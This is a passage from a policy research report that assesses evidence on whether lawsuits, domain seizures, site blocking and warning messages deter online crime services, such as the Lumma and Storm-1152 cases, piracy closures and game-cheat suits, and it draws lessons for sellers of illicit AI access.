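Activity began rising again in the week of October 20, according to Trend Micro's *Increase in Lumma Stealer Activity Coincides with Use of Adaptive Browser Fingerprinting*. Some new copies of the program still contained addresses that Microsoft had taken over, a sign that the operators had become careless. They were also staying off the forums, which looks like restrictive deterrence, because Trend Micro thought they were trying to avoid police and competitors.

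By early 2026 a second security company, Bitdefender, had reported in *LummaStealer Is Getting a Second Life Alongside CastleLoader* that Lumma was "back at scale". Paganini (2026) covered the finding that February in *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption*. A third company, Recorded Future, found in its *2025 Year in Review* (2026) that Vidar had filled the gaps after the actions against Lumma.

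In June 2026 Microsoft sued over StealC, the other program that Lumma's customers had turned to, and Amadey, a service that criminals used to install such programs on victims' computers. The customers who left Lumma had helped make StealC a target. Microsoft treated StealC and Amadey as a single conspiracy because they shared infrastructure, and said that acting against several tools at once would disrupt more of the trade. That may be a sensible response to customers switching tools, but it is too early to tell whether it worked.

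### Storm-1152

The Storm-1152 case is the closest parallel to the AI cases, because the group sold ways around other companies' protections. The Vietnam-based group sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts and tools for passing CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* estimates that the group created about 750 million accounts for sale and earned millions of dollars. Its customers included ransomware groups. In March 2023, fake accounts used to seek free trials caused outages at a large Microsoft customer, which then blocked every new sign-up from an Outlook or Hotmail address.

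The group worked in the open, with a public website, video tutorials and customer support, and took payments through PayPal. At first it sold tools for creating fake accounts. When Microsoft and its partner Arkose Labs, which makes CAPTCHAs, got better at detecting this, the group began creating the accounts itself and selling them.

On December 7, 2023, a federal judge in New York let Microsoft seize four of the group's websites, one that sold accounts and three that sold CAPTCHA tools. Microsoft said the sites had also sold ways to bypass security on other well-known platforms, so the seizure probably helped those companies too. Microsoft also publicly named three people as the operators.

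#### What the 60% figure measures

In its list of cases, Microsoft says the action reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. But in its longer account, it says all sign-up traffic fell by about 60% immediately after the seizure, and that this closely matched the share of sign-ups (60% or more) that Microsoft or its partners later judged abusive.

If there had been 100 sign-ups a minute, 60 of them abusive, a 60% fall in fraudulent sign-ups would have left 64 in total, 24 of them abusive. A 60% fall in all sign-ups would have left 40, the original number of genuine ones, so nearly all the abuse would have stopped. The longer account is probably more reliable because it explains what Microsoft counted, and it implies a much bigger success than the short version.

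Microsoft counted all sign-ups, so the total would have included a rival's fake accounts if customers had quickly switched sellers. But this drop does not show a lasting effect, because Microsoft gave no sign-up totals for later months.

CyberScoop's *Microsoft seizes domain used by Vietnamese group to sell fake accounts, services* gives better evidence of a lasting effect. A Microsoft spokesperson said that Storm-1152 had been creating about 1 million accounts a week before the seizure, and about 1 million in total between then and late July 2024. Over those roughly 33 weeks, the group was therefore working at about 3% of its earlier rate. Even allowing for Microsoft's interest in reporting success, this effect lasted much longer than that of the booter seizures.

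The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, however, because at 1 million accounts a week the group would have needed more than 14 years to create 750 million. Either it had once worked much faster or the figures count different things. If it had already slowed down before the lawsuit, Microsoft's own detection was probably a large part of the reason.

The later figure also covers only Storm-1152. A Microsoft investigator told CyberScoop that various groups in the region offered similar services and that Storm-1152 was the most notorious. Microsoft has not published how many fake accounts the other groups made in the same months.

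#### Why Microsoft went back to court

On January 29, 2024, 53 days after the judge's order, a blog post in Vietnamese announced a new CAPTCHA site called RockCAPTCHA. Microsoft said the same people were behind it. The post acknowledged that the seizure had badly affected their earlier services and promised customers a team with long experience in AI. An investigator told the court that the new business was much smaller and had far fewer customers. Arkose Labs also saw the group trying to hire AI engineers, including students and professors in Vietnam and China.

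On July 23, 2024, 25 weeks after the blog post, the judge approved the seizure of the new site. According to Cahill (2024), the law firm that represented Microsoft, the defendants had violated the first injunction by opening it. They never appeared in court. On August 29 the judge signed the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction*. The order awards no damages, but it leaves the five domains with Microsoft and directs the registries, the hosting companies and Cloudflare not to help the defendants get around the ban.

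Microsoft's lead lawyer on the case said the group's activity had "plummeted to almost zero for quite some time" and that this was "real deterrence". The account figures are consistent with the drop. The claim of deterrence is harder to accept, because three people whom Microsoft had publicly named and a judge had ordered to stop were advertising again within eight weeks. They seem to have sold less because they had lost their customers, which is better described as disruption.

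It is also unclear whether the second seizure ended the business. Microsoft's summary of the case, in a list that runs to June 2026, mentions no arrests or third site, but it also omits the second site.

This is a reasonable model for what a lawsuit against a large seller of AI access could achieve. The seller might come back with a small part of its old business, and the plaintiff would have to keep watching. Microsoft could also block fake accounts on its own systems throughout, just as an AI provider can cancel stolen keys, so it never had to rely on the lawsuit alone.

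### Orders that cover future domains

Microsoft seized RockCAPTCHA without filing a new lawsuit, because the judge added a supplementary injunction to the existing case. In some cases the court also appoints a monitor, an independent person who decides, in place of the judge, whether a newly discovered domain belongs to the defendants. The plaintiff sends the monitor its evidence, and if the monitor agrees, the companies that manage the domain must hand it over or disable it.

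Most of the cases in which Microsoft mentions a monitor concern hackers working for governments. One monitor oversaw a case against a Chinese espionage group from December 2021 until June 2025. Another still serves in a case Microsoft began against a North Korean group in December 2019. In that case, the judge granted a default judgment and a permanent injunction after nobody objected to a magistrate's recommendation (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, *Order*, 2021).

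The speed of a seizure matters because the seller has to earn back the cost of setting up each new domain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller spends $200 on a replacement site and on telling customers about it, then earns $500 a week. If the plaintiff needs 25 weeks to seize the site, the seller takes in $12,500. If the plaintiff needs two days, the seller takes in about $140 and loses money. A seller who expects to lose money this way every time has good reason to quit, even without fearing punishment.

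But a monitor shortens only the time spent in court. According to CyberScoop, Microsoft's investigators had only recently found the January blog post when they asked the judge to act in July. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come before any legal step. A provider that watches a bypass seller's channels, as Microsoft did with Storm-2139, would learn about a new address when the seller's customers do, so it might benefit much more from a monitor.

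The monitor also depends on companies that obey the court, and Lumma's operators responded by moving to Russian hosts. Plaintiffs can sometimes follow a service abroad, though a Russian court is unlikely to be as helpful as a British one. In January 2026 Microsoft obtained orders in Britain and the United States against RedVDS, which rented virtual computers to fraudsters for about $24 a month and used a British hosting company. It was Microsoft's first major civil action against cybercrime outside the United States, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft obtains UK and US court orders to disable cybercrime infrastructure*.

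Microsoft has another continuing programme, Statutory Automated Disruption, which it uses against new infrastructure for Lumma and for pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing program that criminals misuse. Lumma recovered anyway, though continuous pressure may have made the recovery slower or more expensive. The outdated addresses in Lumma's newer copies are a small sign of this, but there is no comparison to show how large the effect was.

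Standing orders also give a private company a lot of power over other people's domains. Nadji and colleagues criticised the order in the 3322.org case because it covered any address "later determined to be associated with malware activity", which let Microsoft add targets without going back to the judge. They proposed independent arbitrators, like those who settle trademark disputes over domain names, as a cheaper and faster alternative to court. Appointing a monitor partly addresses this objection, because someone other than the plaintiff checks each request.

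### Lawsuits that came before arrests

Two of Microsoft's suits against sellers of phishing kits were followed by arrests or prison sentences. In September 2025 Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a security organisation for the healthcare industry, obtained an order to seize 338 domains belonging to RaccoonO365. This service had helped criminals steal at least 5,000 Microsoft passwords in 94 countries, and had recently added an AI-powered product. Arrests in Nigeria followed in December. In the other case, an Egyptian court sentenced members of the Fake ONNX group to prison and fined them about $30,000, fifteen months after Microsoft seized their domains.

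Police in the defendants' own regions made these arrests, and courts there imposed the sentences. Microsoft credits investigations with its international partners for the Nigerian arrests. The lawsuits probably helped by producing evidence that Microsoft could pass on to police. But police may already have been investigating, and nobody has published what they knew before Microsoft sued.

Arrests are also uncommon. Microsoft lists nine cases from late 2023 to June 2026 against people who sold criminal tools or services, and it mentions arrests or sentences in only two of them, Storm-1152 and Storm-2139. Four of the nine date from 2026, so more arrests could follow. Even so, a seller looking at this record might reasonably conclude that the most likely outcome is losing some domains.

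Rival sellers do not seem to have been deterred. RaccoonO365 was already operating when Microsoft sued Fake ONNX in November 2024, and it continued for another ten months, until Microsoft seized RaccoonO365's domains. Tycoon 2FA, a larger phishing service active since 2023, continued through both lawsuits and the arrests in Nigeria. It was producing tens of millions of malicious emails each month before Microsoft and police seized 330 of its domains in early 2026. All three services sold similar products, so their operators had good reason to follow the news. Smaller sellers may have quit without anyone noticing.

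### Google's suits over phishing kits

Google has brought similar cases. In November 2025 it sued the unidentified operators of Lighthouse, a Chinese service that sold kits for fraudulent text messages and the fake websites they link to. Within days, Google reported that the service had shut down. The lawsuit probably prompted the closure, but the operators could have reopened under another name, and Google has an interest in reporting a quick victory.

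In June 2026 Google sued another alleged Chinese operation, which it called the "Outsider Enterprise". Google alleged that the group's software used Google's Gemini model and other AI tools to help fraudsters build scam sites quickly, and that the software had helped them defraud more than 100,000 people (Law360's *Google Sues Phishing Ring Over Using AI To Build Scam Sites*). A federal judge in New York then barred the group's members from using Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams (Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*).

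It is unclear whether the service closed. The ban on using Gemini adds little by itself, because Google can already close accounts that break its rules, and people who are willing to commit fraud may not obey an American judge. AI was also only one component of the product, so the group could still sell the rest of its phishing software if it lost access to Gemini.

The Outsider case came seven months after the Lighthouse case. If the alleged Outsider operators knew about the earlier suit, it did not persuade them to stop, although Google's quick victory should have been about as clear a warning as a civil suit can give.

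### Who counts the successes

Most of the favourable figures come from the plaintiffs. Microsoft says its civil actions have disrupted 32 families of malicious software and state-backed groups, and that its work with police has contributed to more than 780 arrests since 2014. These totals measure the company's activity, not how many of the groups came back or how many arrests would have happened without Microsoft.

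Its individual case summaries have a similar gap. Of the summaries of nine recent cases against sellers, only the one on Storm-1152 gives a measured fall in abuse. The others mostly describe how large the threat was beforehand or how many domains Microsoft seized. Microsoft could often measure more, because it can see attacks on its own customers.

Manos Antonakakis, who worked on *Beheading Hydras*, led a discussion of the problem among security specialists. According to USENIX's announcement of the discussion, *Revisiting Takedowns*, only a handful of takedowns could be objectively evaluated and judged successful, and the popular press celebrated short-term gains while specialists dealt with the aftermath of failed operations.

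Microsoft also sues selectively. Its investigators consider whether a law applies, whether an American court has jurisdiction, whether the company is willing to name people publicly, and whether the likely effect is worth the cost. They typically pursue only the most serious or persistent groups. This selection could make lawsuits look more effective than they would be against an ordinary seller, because Microsoft avoids cases it expects to achieve little, or less effective, because persistent groups are the hardest to discourage.

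The security companies that reported Lumma's return have the opposite interest. But Trend Micro and Bitdefender found the recovery separately, and Trend Micro also reported the months when Lumma's activity fell.

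## Studies of lawsuits against file sharing and cheating tools

Much of what we know about civil takedowns of crime services comes from the companies that brought them. The evidence on copyright enforcement is better because economists have measured file sharing, film sales and web traffic before and after particular lawsuits and closures since 2003. Microsoft based two of its claims against Storm-2139 on copyright law, and game publishers have used it against sellers of cheating software.

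### Suing individual file sharers

In 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, began suing individuals who shared music online. On networks such as KaZaA, members kept the files on their own computers, so every member who let others copy them was a small supplier. The RIAA subpoenaed internet providers for names, and its first large wave of lawsuits had 261 defendants.

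The file sharers whom the RIAA sued were much easier to reach than a bypass seller abroad. According to EFF (2008), a digital-rights group that criticised the suits, the first students sued settled for between $12,000 and $17,500 each, and one of them paid with all their savings from three years of work.

Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, tracked 2,056 KaZaA users in 2003 and 2004 without contacting them. They chose the users from the 6,000 most active, with an even spread of musical genres, and compared their sharing before and after four legal events. Most heavy sharers cut the number of files they offered, typically by more than 90%, according to a passage of the study quoted in Freezenet's *What Filesharing Studies Really Say*. Most lighter sharers also cut back.

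This response is much larger than any that online sellers in the earlier sections showed to a civil suit. It also makes sense in Becker's terms. Few people were sued, but those who were could expect to pay, and the heaviest sharers had the most reason to think they would be next.

Even so, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a wide selection of music remained available. If 1,000 people shared a song and 900 stopped, anyone could still copy it from the other 100. The lawsuits could therefore deter most sharers without making music much harder to get. The researchers suggested that the industry might do better to try new ways of selling music than to sue potential customers.

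Their method is limited because they had no comparison group that the lawsuits could not have affected, and because someone who stopped offering files could still download other people's or move to another network. Surveys fill part of this gap. Pew Research Center's *Sharp decline in music file swappers*, based on a telephone survey of 1,358 people, found that the share of online Americans who downloaded music had halved since the suits of September 2003. A fifth of those who still downloaded or shared files said they did so less often because of the suits. But people may not admit to a stranger on the telephone that they do something others are being sued for. Bachmann's *Lesson Spurned* (2007) also used Pew's data and found that the suits reduced music downloading but hardly changed how many people took part in file-sharing networks.

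The RIAA described its lawsuits as a strong deterrent. Fred von Lohmann, a lawyer at EFF, disputed this in IP-Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008). He argued that people who have quit will naturally mention the lawsuits, so it is more useful to ask how many kept sharing files despite knowing about them. The same objection applies to the frightened messages that Microsoft published from Storm-2139's channels.

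The effect of legal threats can fade. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, summarise a study of a Swedish law that made it easier for copyright owners to take file sharers to court. Music sales rose by 36% for six months, then returned to normal as enforcement weakened.

### Megaupload

Suing users was expensive and unpopular, so copyright owners and governments increasingly went after websites. In January 2012 the US Justice Department closed Megaupload, a site where people stored files and shared links to them. Megaupload held about 25 million gigabytes of data and accounted for about 4% of the world's internet traffic. The department brought a criminal indictment, so any deterrent effect was probably stronger than that of a civil suit.

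If the closure pushed people towards legal films, sales should have risen most in countries where Megaupload was most popular. In December 2011 just under 2% of American internet users visited Megaupload or its sister site for streaming, compared with nearly 17% in Spain. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, used this difference to study weekly online sales and rentals of films from three major studios in 12 countries. Their model has this form:

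log(weekly sales) = country level + week + country trend + b × M × After

The model relates the change in a country's sales after Megaupload closed to the share of its internet users who had visited the site. Estimates of the coefficient on that share run from about 2.5 to 3.3. At 2.5, the model implies that sales in the weeks after the closure were about 53% higher in Spain, and about 5% higher in the United States, than they would otherwise have been.

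Danaher and Smith estimate that the closure of Megaupload raised revenue from online film sales and rentals by 6.5–8.5% over 18 weeks across the 12 countries. They found no similar pattern in the same season a year later, so seasonal change is unlikely to explain the increase. But the United States made up about 63% of the purchases before the closure, while most of the visible relationship for sales came from France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico. The overall estimate therefore depends on Americans having reacted to the closure much as people in those four countries did.

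Most former users did not switch to buying films. About 24 million people in the 12 countries had visited the two sites in December 2011, and the closure added at most about 66,000 purchases and rentals a week. Over 18 weeks that is about 1.2 million, or one for every 20 former visitors. The data cover only online sales by three studios, so the share of people who bought something legally was probably higher. Still, the closure may have changed the habits of only a small minority, even though it substantially raised the studios' revenue.

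The closure also seems to have frightened some competitors. Within days, the rival storage sites Filesonic and Fileserve stopped letting people download files that someone else had uploaded, and many others followed, according to *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018). This is among the clearest signs of general deterrence in the research on online services, since these companies gave up the most popular part of their business before anyone had shut them down. But Aguiar and colleagues cite evidence that new storage sites entered the market faster after the closure than before it.

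### kino.to

Aguiar and colleagues mainly study kino.to, a German site that police closed seven months before Megaupload was shut down. The site organised links to pirated films and television programmes, most of which were stored on other companies' servers. Police arrested 13 people, and courts later sentenced six of the site's managers to up to four and a half years in prison.

The researchers had records of every web page that 20,000 people visited during 2011, 5,000 each in Germany, France, Italy and Britain. Nobody in the French, Italian or British groups used kino.to, so they served as the comparison group. The researchers compared how German users' behavior changed after the site closed with how behavior changed in the other three countries, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

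After kino.to closed, its former users cut their visits to pirate streaming sites by about 27%, although kino.to had received 79% of German visits to such sites. Among Germans as a whole, visits fell by 4.5%. Visits to cinema websites, legal video services and DVD pages on Amazon did not measurably rise.

Switching was easy, since about 43% of kino.to's users had already visited another pirate site. The second-largest site's share of the market rose from about 10% to 55% in the first four weeks. A new site with a similar name, kinoX.to, then opened and immediately took 20%. By the end of the year no single site dominated, so police would have had to close several sites to repeat the effect of the June shutdown.

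News coverage even seems to have brought in new users. Germans who had never visited kino.to but read about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%, mostly after reading articles that named other sites or said viewers had nothing to fear from the law. The sample included only 100 such people, and they may already have been curious about pirate sites when they chose to read the articles. The increase was also smaller than 35% suggests. The researchers added one to each person's weekly count before calculating percentages, so for someone who had never visited such a site, 35% is roughly one visit every three weeks. Publicity had a similar side effect for WormGPT, whose name became valuable to other sellers after the press exposed its developer.

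### Why the two closures had different results

Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what the authorities removed. When Megaupload closed, the films on its servers disappeared, and links to them on other websites stopped working. Replacing so many files would have been expensive. After kino.to closed, the films stayed online, because fewer than 1% of its links led to storage that its owners controlled. A new site only had to collect the links again, and kino.to had listed about ten for each film.

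Germans in 2011 had few good legal ways to watch films online, which may also have mattered. Netflix did not arrive in Germany until 2014. The researchers expect that more people would have switched if legal services had been better and cheaper.

Part of the difference could come from the measurements. Danaher and Smith had the studios' sales figures, whereas Aguiar and colleagues had records of website visits. Those records did not include purchases inside Apple's iTunes program, one of the main places to buy films online. Aguiar and colleagues could therefore have missed a small rise in German sales, but the missing purchases would hardly explain the rapid move to other pirate sites.

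### Blocking one site or many

British courts provided a better test of the effect of scale because they used the same measure three times in the same country. They ordered the six largest internet providers, which had about 98% of the market, to block customers' access to certain pirate sites. Blocking leaves the films online and punishes no one. Danaher and colleagues used browsing records to compare people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never visited them.

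| Order | Visits to the blocked sites | Other pirate sites | Paid streaming services |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012: The Pirate Bay | Down 80–95% | Visits to similar sites rose | No lasting change |
| November 2013: 19 sites | Down 80–90% | Visits to storage sites fell, others did not | Up 8% among affected users |
| November 2014: 53 sites | Down 88% | Visits fell | Up 7–12% among affected users |

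After the 2012 order, some heavy users also turned to virtual private networks, which can make a British customer appear to be in another country. When many sites became unreachable at once, fewer people knew a good alternative, and more people switched to legal services.

The researchers considered whether fear might explain this, since 53 blocked sites could suggest a serious crackdown. They thought it unlikely because visits to storage sites fell in 2013 but visits to torrent sites, which help users copy files directly from each other, did not, and frightened people should have avoided both. The blocked sites had included popular collections of links to the storage sites, so the simpler explanation is that people could no longer find the files. The orders worked by disruption and probably deterred few people.

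The 2014 order added only about one visit to a paid service every four to six months for each affected user. Danaher and colleagues observed users for only three months after each order, so they don't know whether people eventually found new pirate sites. Heavy users' visits to other pirate sites were already falling slightly before the 2014 order, and the researchers don't say how much of the later fall the order caused.

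Paid streaming also became better established between 2012 and 2014, as the number of blocked sites grew. Netflix had opened in Britain only four months before the Pirate Bay order, so users had less-established services to move to than they did by the time of the later orders. The 2012 order might have had more effect if it had come two years later, so the comparison probably exaggerates the importance of blocking many sites at once.

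The film industry also has ties to much of this research. The Motion Picture Association of America gives money to the Carnegie Mellon University programme behind the British study, and three studios supplied the sales figures for the Megaupload study. Danaher said in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* that researchers who receive studio data through the programme have a guaranteed right to publish whatever they find. The publication of the Pirate Bay result, which does not help the industry's case, is some evidence that they use that right.

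### Lawsuits against sellers of game cheats

Cheating software for online games resembles AI bypass tools more than pirated films do. A customer pays for a program that aims automatically or shows opponents through walls. The game's publisher tries to detect the program, and the seller updates it to avoid detection. EngineOwning, which sold cheats for Activision's *Call of Duty* games, charged as little as €4.49 for three days, according to Hitmarker's *Activision awarded $14.5 million in lawsuit against Call of Duty cheat provider*.

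Activision's legal claims also resembled Microsoft's, and included computer fraud, racketeering and breaches of the US copyright law on breaking digital locks, according to Windows Central's *Developer behind Call of Duty cheats*. Until 2024 no case against cheat developers had reached trial, partly because the developers were often anonymous (MBHB's *Destiny developer obtains first of its kind jury verdict against hackers* (2024)). In May 2024, Bungie won a jury verdict and Activision a default judgment within days of each other.

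| | Bungie v. AimJunkies | Activision v. EngineOwning |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 2021 | 2022 |
| Response | Defendants fought the case before a jury | Defendants stopped responding in 2023 |
| Award | $63,210 from the jury and about $4.4 million in arbitration | $14,465,600 by default and $292,912 in legal fees |
| Afterwards | The parties ended the appeal by agreement | EngineOwning said it would not comply |

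In the first case, Bungie, which makes the game *Destiny 2*, sued the company behind the website AimJunkies and several people connected to it. A private arbitrator heard some of the claims, and in June 2023 a federal judge confirmed the arbitrator's award and a permanent ban, according to Perkins Coie (2023), Bungie's law firm. A jury awarded $63,210, according to WSGR, another law firm, which was less than 2% of the arbitrator's award. The verdict was still the first to hold a cheat maker liable for copyright infringement. After AimJunkies gave up its appeal, comments to TorrentFreak suggested that it accepted full responsibility (*Bungie’s Copyright Battle Against Cheat Seller AimJunkies Ends with Final Capitulation*).

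Activision's lawsuit against the cheat maker EngineOwning grew to more than 25 defendants, whose American lawyers lost contact with them and withdrew, according to TorrentFreak's *Activision Wins $14.5m Judgment After EngineOwning Cheat Makers Bailed Out*. Four defendants said in July 2023 that they would represent themselves, but the court heard nothing more from them. On May 28, 2024, the judge granted a default judgment, banned further sales and ordered EngineOwning to hand over its domain, according to PC Gamer's *Activision wins $14.5 million in lawsuit against Call of Duty cheat maker*.

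The $14,465,600 award against EngineOwning is exactly 72,328 times $200, the legal minimum for each violation, and the cheats had more than 72,000 downloads. The judge therefore seems to have awarded the smallest sum the law allowed for each download, so the size of the award is little evidence of how much harm the judge thought EngineOwning had done.

EngineOwning said it did not intend to pay or give up the domain, according to Total Gaming Network's *Cheat maker vows to keep making Call of Duty cheats*. The domain ended in .to, which belongs to Tonga, so Activision could not simply take the order to the American company that runs .com and .net. As with the hypothetical reseller in the example of Becker's model, a larger judgment makes little difference if the plaintiff cannot collect it. News coverage of the two cases does not report how much, if anything, either publisher has collected.

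EngineOwning also claimed that "all the guys targeted in the lawsuit are inactive", according to MMOBomb's *Activision Wins $14.5 Million Lawsuit Against Call Of Duty Cheat Maker EngineOwning* (2024). If that was true, the lawsuit may have deterred the people Activision named while others kept the business going. But the claim also suited the defendants, since people who had supposedly left could deny having control over the domain or the sales. Activision won the lawsuit, but the case did little to close the business.

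The contrast between the two cases suggests that a plaintiff's ability to reach the defendants matters more than the amount it wins. AimJunkies' operators defended themselves for years and then gave up, perhaps partly because the award could cost them money. These are only two cases, though, and neither shows whether other cheat sellers quit.

Cheat prices could help to separate the effect of lawsuits from that of technical defences. If better detection makes cheats harder to maintain, cheats should cost more for games with stronger anti-cheat systems. If lawsuits also deter sellers, cheats should cost more for games whose publishers often sue than for equally well-defended games whose publishers do not. EngineOwning was able to offer a short trial for €4.49 during an expensive lawsuit, though this price cannot establish either effect.

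### Buyers with and without a legal alternative

The gains that economists found from closing or blocking pirate sites went mostly to legal sellers, because people who could no longer find a pirated film could buy it or subscribe to a streaming service. Similarly, some customers of AI relays want an ordinary model at a lower price. If their relay closed, they might buy access from the provider, whose account rules and monitoring would then apply again. But researchers who use relays because American companies do not serve their countries have no good official service to switch to, much like German film viewers in 2011. They would probably look for another relay or use a Chinese company's model.

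Buyers of forbidden output, like people who want to cheat in a game, have no legal version of what they want. If a seller is shut down, its buyers can give up, find another seller or run an open model themselves. Open models without safeguards resemble the music on KaZaA in that so many people already have copies that scaring off most distributors would not make them scarce.

Most relays resemble kino.to because they lead customers to models that run elsewhere. If a court seizes only the relay's website, another site can sell access through the same accounts. When the provider closes those accounts, the effect is more like the closure of Megaupload, because every site that depends on them loses its access to the models.

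The British orders suggest that a plaintiff should act against many relays at once, so that customers cannot easily find a replacement. Preventing this would be difficult as long as customers can find another relay by asking a chatbot.

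## Warnings, arrests and naming aimed at individuals

The record industry's lawsuits made many file sharers cut back, probably because each could imagine being sued next. Warnings are meant to create the same worry without a lawsuit, by telling people that what they are about to do is illegal or that someone is watching. Unlike with lawsuits, researchers can test warnings by showing them to people chosen at random and comparing those people with others who saw no warning.

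### Warnings to intruders

Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, ran two experiments with 86 and 502 decoy computers at an American university and recorded more than 4,800 intrusions. After a break-in, some of the computers displayed a banner warning that the intruder had no right to be there. Intruders who saw the banner did not leave immediately and came back just as often, but they stayed for less time. According to *Study finds that warning banners deter hackers*, a summary from START, a research centre that helped fund the work, the probability that an intruder would end a session sooner rose by more than 20% when the banner appeared.

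Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, checked whether intruders typed any commands, because someone who types nothing can do little damage. Intruders broke into each of the 660 computers about 4.5 times, whether or not it showed a banner. In sessions longer than 50 seconds, intruders who had seen the banner were 8% less likely to type anything (START's *Surveillance banners reduce severity, not number, of hacking incidents*).

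Both results look like restrictive deterrence, but many of the intruders were probably programs. Researchers repeated the 2014 experiment on the same network in 2018 and 2019 and added a group of computers that displayed meaningless Latin text as long as the warning. Neither the warning nor the Latin text significantly shortened the intrusions. In 3,619 of the 3,795 sessions, nobody typed anything by hand. An attack program that expects a short reply may stop when it receives a long one, whatever the words mean, so the earlier experiments may have measured how software handles unexpected text.

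Legal threats may also backfire on people who do read them. *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Jones in which a moral appeal reduced the number of commands intruders typed, while a legal threat increased it, though the increase was not statistically significant. The paper also reviews evidence that, outside computing, signs reduced unsafe driving and open drug dealing but had no effect on prostitution, and that signs about pickpockets may have encouraged theft by advertising the opportunity.

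Banner trials were the only studies of their kind that met the evidence standard of *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a review by the Dutch crime research institute NSCR. These trials are a poor guide to the trade in AI access. The thieves Pillar Security recorded also used automated programs to find unprotected AI servers, so a banner on such a server would mostly reach software rather than people.

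### Warnings to people looking for forbidden images

Trials with human participants have found much larger effects. Australian researchers built a real bodybuilding website and advertised it on social media to young men. The site carried fake adverts for pornography of women who had just reached adulthood, or for free pornography in return for uploading a sexual picture of a woman. When visitors clicked on one, a program randomly chose whether to show a warning, and the researchers counted how many still tried to enter the advertised site, which did not exist.

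The table shows three of these trials. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, describes the 2021 trial. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial about uploading pictures. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) compares threats with offers of help.

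| Trial | People | Message | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 199 | Viewing may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest | 73% | 48% |
| 2022 | 528 | Sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime | 60% | 43%, or 38% with an animation |
| 2024 | 474 | A threat, or an offer of help | About 75% | 35–47% |

The 2021 row covers only one of that trial's four messages because CrimeSolutions reports figures for only that one. The 2024 trial may not be independent evidence, because the researchers may have used the same control group in both trials. Both control groups had 100 people, and the 2024 results imply the same 73% rate of attempts as in 2021.

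Prichard and colleagues give their 2024 results as odds ratios, which can make an effect sound larger than it is. The share of people who tried to enter fell by about half, from 73% without a warning to 35% after the threat. The odds fell from 2.7 (73 to 27) to 0.54 (35 to 65), which gives an odds ratio of 5.

The offers of help had odds ratios of 3 and 4, so fear of the police cannot explain the whole effect. An unexpected message may make people stop and think, or feel that someone has noticed them. The men had also clicked on an advert on a fitness website, so they were probably less determined than someone who had gone looking for the material. The researchers could not see whether those who turned back went to another site later that day.

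Some people who have gone to more trouble to hide also respond to warnings. Ahmia, a search engine for sites on Tor, blocks searches for child sexual abuse material. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, tested different warnings on it for 140 days, during which people made over 3 million such searches. Each warning linked to an anonymous self-help programme. People clicked the link in 15.67% of warnings during the campaign, up from 8.73% before it. Every new message did better than a neutral one, and a message about harm did best.

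Clicking a link to help does not show that someone stopped searching. Protect Children, the Finnish charity that led the project, reported on the same experiment in *Preventive Pathways* (2026). Three in four surveyed searchers who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. That figure is self-reported and combines people who stopped with people who only thought about it.

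These trials all concern people who want to see or share something. They suggest that warnings could turn away some people who look for nudify tools or chatbots without safeguards. None tested a warning on someone who makes money selling such things.

### Britain's search adverts

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA, which later ran the decoy booter sites, paid Google to show adverts to people aged 16 to 24 in the United Kingdom who searched for booters. The adverts carried the agency's name and a warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal, and linked to articles on gaming websites. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

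Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, used honeypot counts to compare attacks on British addresses before and during the campaign. Attacks on Britain had been rising steadily since July 2016, with a slope of 2.9 on their weekly graph. During the campaign the slope fell to 0.1, almost flat, while attacks on the United States kept rising. The researchers used the American trend to represent the rest of the world.

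The comparison assumes that British attacks would have kept growing like American ones without the adverts. Only Britain had the adverts, so anything else that happened there in those months could also explain the change. NCA officers were visiting young people at home and inviting them to workshops during the same period. Police also closed Webstresser in April 2018, though this reduced attacks on the United States as well.

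The honeypots record the victim's country, which may differ from the attacker's country, where the adverts were shown. Collier and colleagues argue that the two usually match because online games tend to pair players from the same country. But in leaked data from one booter, only 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If the British share was similar, about half of the attacks on Britain came from people abroad who could not have seen the adverts.

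The adverts probably did not need to deter many people to flatten the trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that booters have 1,000 British customers, a third of whom quit each month, and that 350 new ones arrive, so the total grows by about 17 a month. Adverts that turned away 5% of the newcomers would stop that growth. Collier and colleagues found that most booter customers buy a few attacks and then leave, so if the adverts had turned away most newcomers, attacks should have fallen quickly. Attacks stayed flat instead, which fits a small effect better. The adverts' reach was also modest. In January 2018 Google displayed them about 12,700 times, and people clicked on them 517 times.

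In their earlier study, Collier and colleagues wrote that demand stopped rising for seven or eight months. The adverts ran for about six months, so growth seems to have resumed soon after they ended. This makes sense if the adverts mainly reached newcomers, because people who started searching after the campaign would not have seen them.

### Seven later campaigns in Europe

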